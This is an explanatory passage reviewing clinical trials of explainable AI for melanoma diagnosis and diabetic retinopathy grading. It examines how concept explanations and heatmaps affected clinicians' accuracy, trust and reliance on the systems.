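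Accuracy in this trial also did not fully measure the quality of clinicians' decisions. Clinicians could choose "melanoma", "nevus (excise)" or "nevus (leave in)", and the researchers counted both nevus answers as the same diagnosis. But a clinician who mistakes a melanoma for a nevus and excises it has still removed the cancer. An explanation that changed the clinician's answer from "leave in" to "excise" could therefore save a patient's life without improving the clinician's accuracy.

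Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a special magnifier) seemed to gain slightly more from the explanation, though the correlation was weak (0.2). The group who rarely used dermoscopy had the highest accuracy with the prediction alone and the largest decline when the explanation was added. This pattern is plausible because a list of technical features helps only those who can recognise them.

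### How much did trust rise?

Chanda and colleagues report that the explanation increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%. However, average ratings on scales from 1 to 10 rose by only about 3.5%, from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from about 6.7 to 7.0 for trust.

The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage changes in individual ratings, which exaggerate increases. If one rating rises from 4 to 8 and another falls from 8 to 4, the average rating stays at 6, but the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25%. The increases in the trial were statistically significant, although the test treated 1,714 ratings from 116 people as independent. Overall, the explanation raised trust and confidence by about a quarter of a point out of ten.

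Clinicians' trust also depended little on how certain the system was. The explanation showed them whether the system had found strong evidence for any feature, but their average trust was 6.95 when it had and 6.96 when it hadn't. Trust depended much more on whether clinicians agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.6 when they did and 4.8 when they didn't.

When clinicians and the system both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians also reported somewhat higher trust if the system's reasons matched those they had given in the first phase (a correlation of 0.23). Agreement about reasons is a poor test of a diagnosis, partly because of confirmation bias and partly because experts' reasons vary so much. On a scale from 0 to 1, two clinicians' lists of features for the same image overlapped by an average of only 0.28, compared with 0.27 between the system and the clinicians.

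### A second melanoma trial

The team repeated the comparison with a modified system and tracked the dermatologists' eye movements (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*). In this trial, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanation, and this time the difference was significant (p = 0.013).

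For a dermatologist with 16 images, the 2.8-point increase is less than half an image. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The increase was 3.2 points for those who took part through a webcam and 2.3 for those who wore an eye-tracking device. Only the webcam result was statistically significant, but the device group had just 25 people and its increase was not much smaller, so the two results don't really conflict.

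The researchers suggest three reasons why this trial succeeded and the earlier one did not. The dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, without rating their confidence and trust. The system was more accurate, at 86.5% on the team's internal test images. It also showed only its most confident explanation, whereas the 2024 version could list several features. If that last change made the difference, it would be useful to designers because it takes no extra effort. But all three changed at once, so it's unclear from this trial which one mattered.

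Chance alone may explain the different results. The averages and p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of about −1 to +3 points for the 2024 trial and +0.6 to +5 points for the 2025 trial. A true benefit of one or two points would fit both.

The fixed order is a greater concern here, because a benefit of 2.8 points is small enough that practice could explain it. Every dermatologist saw the prediction alone first and the explanation at least two weeks later, with the same images in the same sequence. The researchers cite studies in which radiologists had trouble recognising images they had seen before. That reasonably addresses the worry about memory, but someone can forget every image and still get better at the task. The researchers acknowledge that dermatologists may also have been more diligent in one phase than in the other. The trial had no condition without aid, so it can't show how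 much the system as a whole helped.

The published article doesn't state how often the dermatologists accepted wrong predictions, but the eye-tracking data include counts of agreement for 753 diagnoses. Agreement rose from 85.5% without the explanation to 87.4% with it. If the system was right on 86.5% of these images and the dermatologists' accuracy matched the overall averages, they accepted about 88% of its right predictions without the explanation and just over 90% with it. Their acceptance of wrong predictions would have fallen from about 71% to 67%. This is how appropriate reliance should look, and it is the opposite of the pattern in 2024. But the estimate depends on several assumptions and small differences, so it is more a reason to report these figures in future trials than a finding.

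The explanation also took some effort to use. When the dermatologists agreed with the system, their eyes came to rest about 17 times per image with the explanation and 14 times without it. When they disagreed, the numbers were 23 and 20. At about 0.3 seconds each, the extra looks add roughly a second, which is negligible, and some of them were presumably at the explanation itself. The gain in accuracy did not depend on how many years the dermatologists had practised. The 2024 trial had asked how often clinicians used dermoscopy, which may be a better measure of whether they could use the explanation.

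Neither trial measured the effect of the concepts alone, because the explanations always combined named features with outlined regions. In the 2024 trial, they also included the strength of the evidence. The outlines may account for most of the effect, by making dermatologists look again at the right place. Both systems were also trained to predict features that dermatologists had labelled. Regression concept vectors for an ordinary classifier would produce a different and possibly less reliable kind of explanation, so these results can't be assumed to apply to them.

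### Heatmaps for diabetic retinopathy

*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) tested heatmaps rather than concept explanations. Ten ophthalmologists graded diabetic retinopathy in 1,796 retinal images from 1,612 patients without aid, with the algorithm's grades, or with its grades and a heatmap. The heatmaps came from integrated gradients, a method that adds up each pixel's effect on the score as a blank image gradually changes into the real one.

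For moderate or worse retinopathy, the trade publication Ophthalmology 360 reports accuracy of 79% without aid, 88% with the grades, and 89% with the grades and heatmap. These figures are probably sensitivities (the share of diseased eyes that the ophthalmologists recognised), since the article mentions specificity separately. Either way, the grades added nine points and the heatmap about one more. In most cases, the grades alone were as effective as the grades with the heatmap.

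Google Research's *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, another account of the study, makes the heatmap look more useful. It says that showing explanations to ophthalmologists can increase both accuracy and confidence. That describes the whole system fairly well, but most of the improvement came from the grades.

The survey *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* states that the assistance also improved on "the model predictions alone". That phrase could refer to ophthalmologists who saw the predictions without heatmaps, or to the algorithm working without an ophthalmologist. The second meaning fits the other reports better. According to Health Imaging, retina specialists with assistance were more accurate than the algorithm alone. This is encouraging because it means the specialists added something of their own, but it isn't evidence that the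 heatmap helped.

The survey also reports that ophthalmologists were less accurate for patients without retinopathy when the model assisted them. For this result, it doesn't separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the grades. Health Imaging describes a general improvement with the grades alone, so the heatmaps are the more likely cause. A heatmap can highlight parts of a healthy retina, which an ophthalmologist may mistake for lesions. A list of conceptual sensitivities could also suggest a lesion that the eye doesn't have.

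A loss of accuracy in healthy eyes is easy to underestimate. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 800 have no retinopathy. If the heatmap raises accuracy by one percentage point for patients with the disease and lowers it by one point for the others, two more patients get the right grade and eight more get a wrong one. The heatmap might still be worth using, because a missed case is usually worse than a false alarm, but the average accuracy over all the images would not show this trade-off.

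Heatmaps also slowed grading. When the team presented an earlier version of the study at a conference, Nale (2018) reported that assistance added 10 to 30 seconds per image. Grading became faster during the experiment in all three conditions, most with the heatmap, so unfamiliarity probably caused part of the delay.

### More trust without more accuracy

In the 2024 melanoma trial, clinicians' trust and confidence rose, but their accuracy didn't clearly improve. Chanda and colleagues see the added trust as a benefit, because clinicians are more likely to use a system they trust, and it can help only if they use it. They mention an earlier large study in which participants mostly ignored the explanations.

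A calculation with hypothetical rates of use illustrates their argument. In the trial, the prediction alone raised accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. If half of all clinicians used such a system, their average accuracy would be about 69.3%. If an explanation persuaded three quarters of them to use it, the average would rise to about 70.8%, even if the explanation didn't change anyone's accuracy with the system. But everyone in the trial received the predictions, and nobody measured whether clinicians would choose to use the system in their own practice. A quarter-point increase in trust may not change that choice.

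On the less favourable reading, the explanation makes clinicians accept predictions without helping them judge which ones are right. Two findings fit this reading. In the study of six clinicians in Ud Din and colleagues' review, concept scores and typical examples increased confidence even in wrong predictions. Dermatologists also trusted the system equally whether its evidence was strong or weak. Ghassemi and colleagues, as summarised by Innani and colleagues, argue that current explanations often give "false hope" when the decision concerns an individual patient. They prefer thorough validation of the system. Chanda and colleagues agree that validation is necessary but think clinicians also need to see a system's reasons before their trust in it is justified.

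Which reading is right depends partly on how accurate the system is. Suppose an explanation makes clinicians accept x points more of the system's predictions, whether they are right or wrong. From the formula for the reader's accuracy, the change is

a · x − (1 − a) · x = (2a − 1) · x

When a two-way classifier is right 81% of the time, clinicians who accept five percentage points more of its predictions raise their accuracy by about three points. At 60%, the gain is one point, and below 50%, accepting more predictions lowers accuracy. Blind trust therefore helps on average when the classifier works well, but over-reliance is most dangerous for patients whose cases it often gets wrong, such as those with a rare type of lesion. The accuracy of the 2025 melanoma system fell from 86.5% to 76.9% on images from another clinic, so a hospital can't assume it will get the published accuracy.

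But if an explanation provides only general trust, a hospital could get the same effect more simply by telling clinicians how accurate the system is. The clinicians in the 2024 trial already had the system's sensitivity and specificity. A concept explanation could add help with individual cases, by letting a clinician see that the system has reported a feature that isn't there. Innani and colleagues use the term contestability for the ability of pathologists and patients to inspect, challenge and override a system's output. Clinicians can already override a prediction that has no explanation, so adding one usefully improves contestability if it helps them better judge when to do so.

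Concept explanations can improve clinicians' decisions only if the named features are right when the diagnosis is right and wrong when it is wrong, and often they aren't. *ReCAP* (2026), which concerns systems that check one concept after another, concludes that a correct diagnosis does not imply a reliable explanation. If a system correctly predicts melanoma but names a feature that the lesion doesn't have, a dermatologist who checks for that feature may reject the prediction. If it wrongly predicts melanoma but names a feature that is present, checking may persuade her to accept it. In both cases, using the explanation as its designers intended has made her diagnosis worse.
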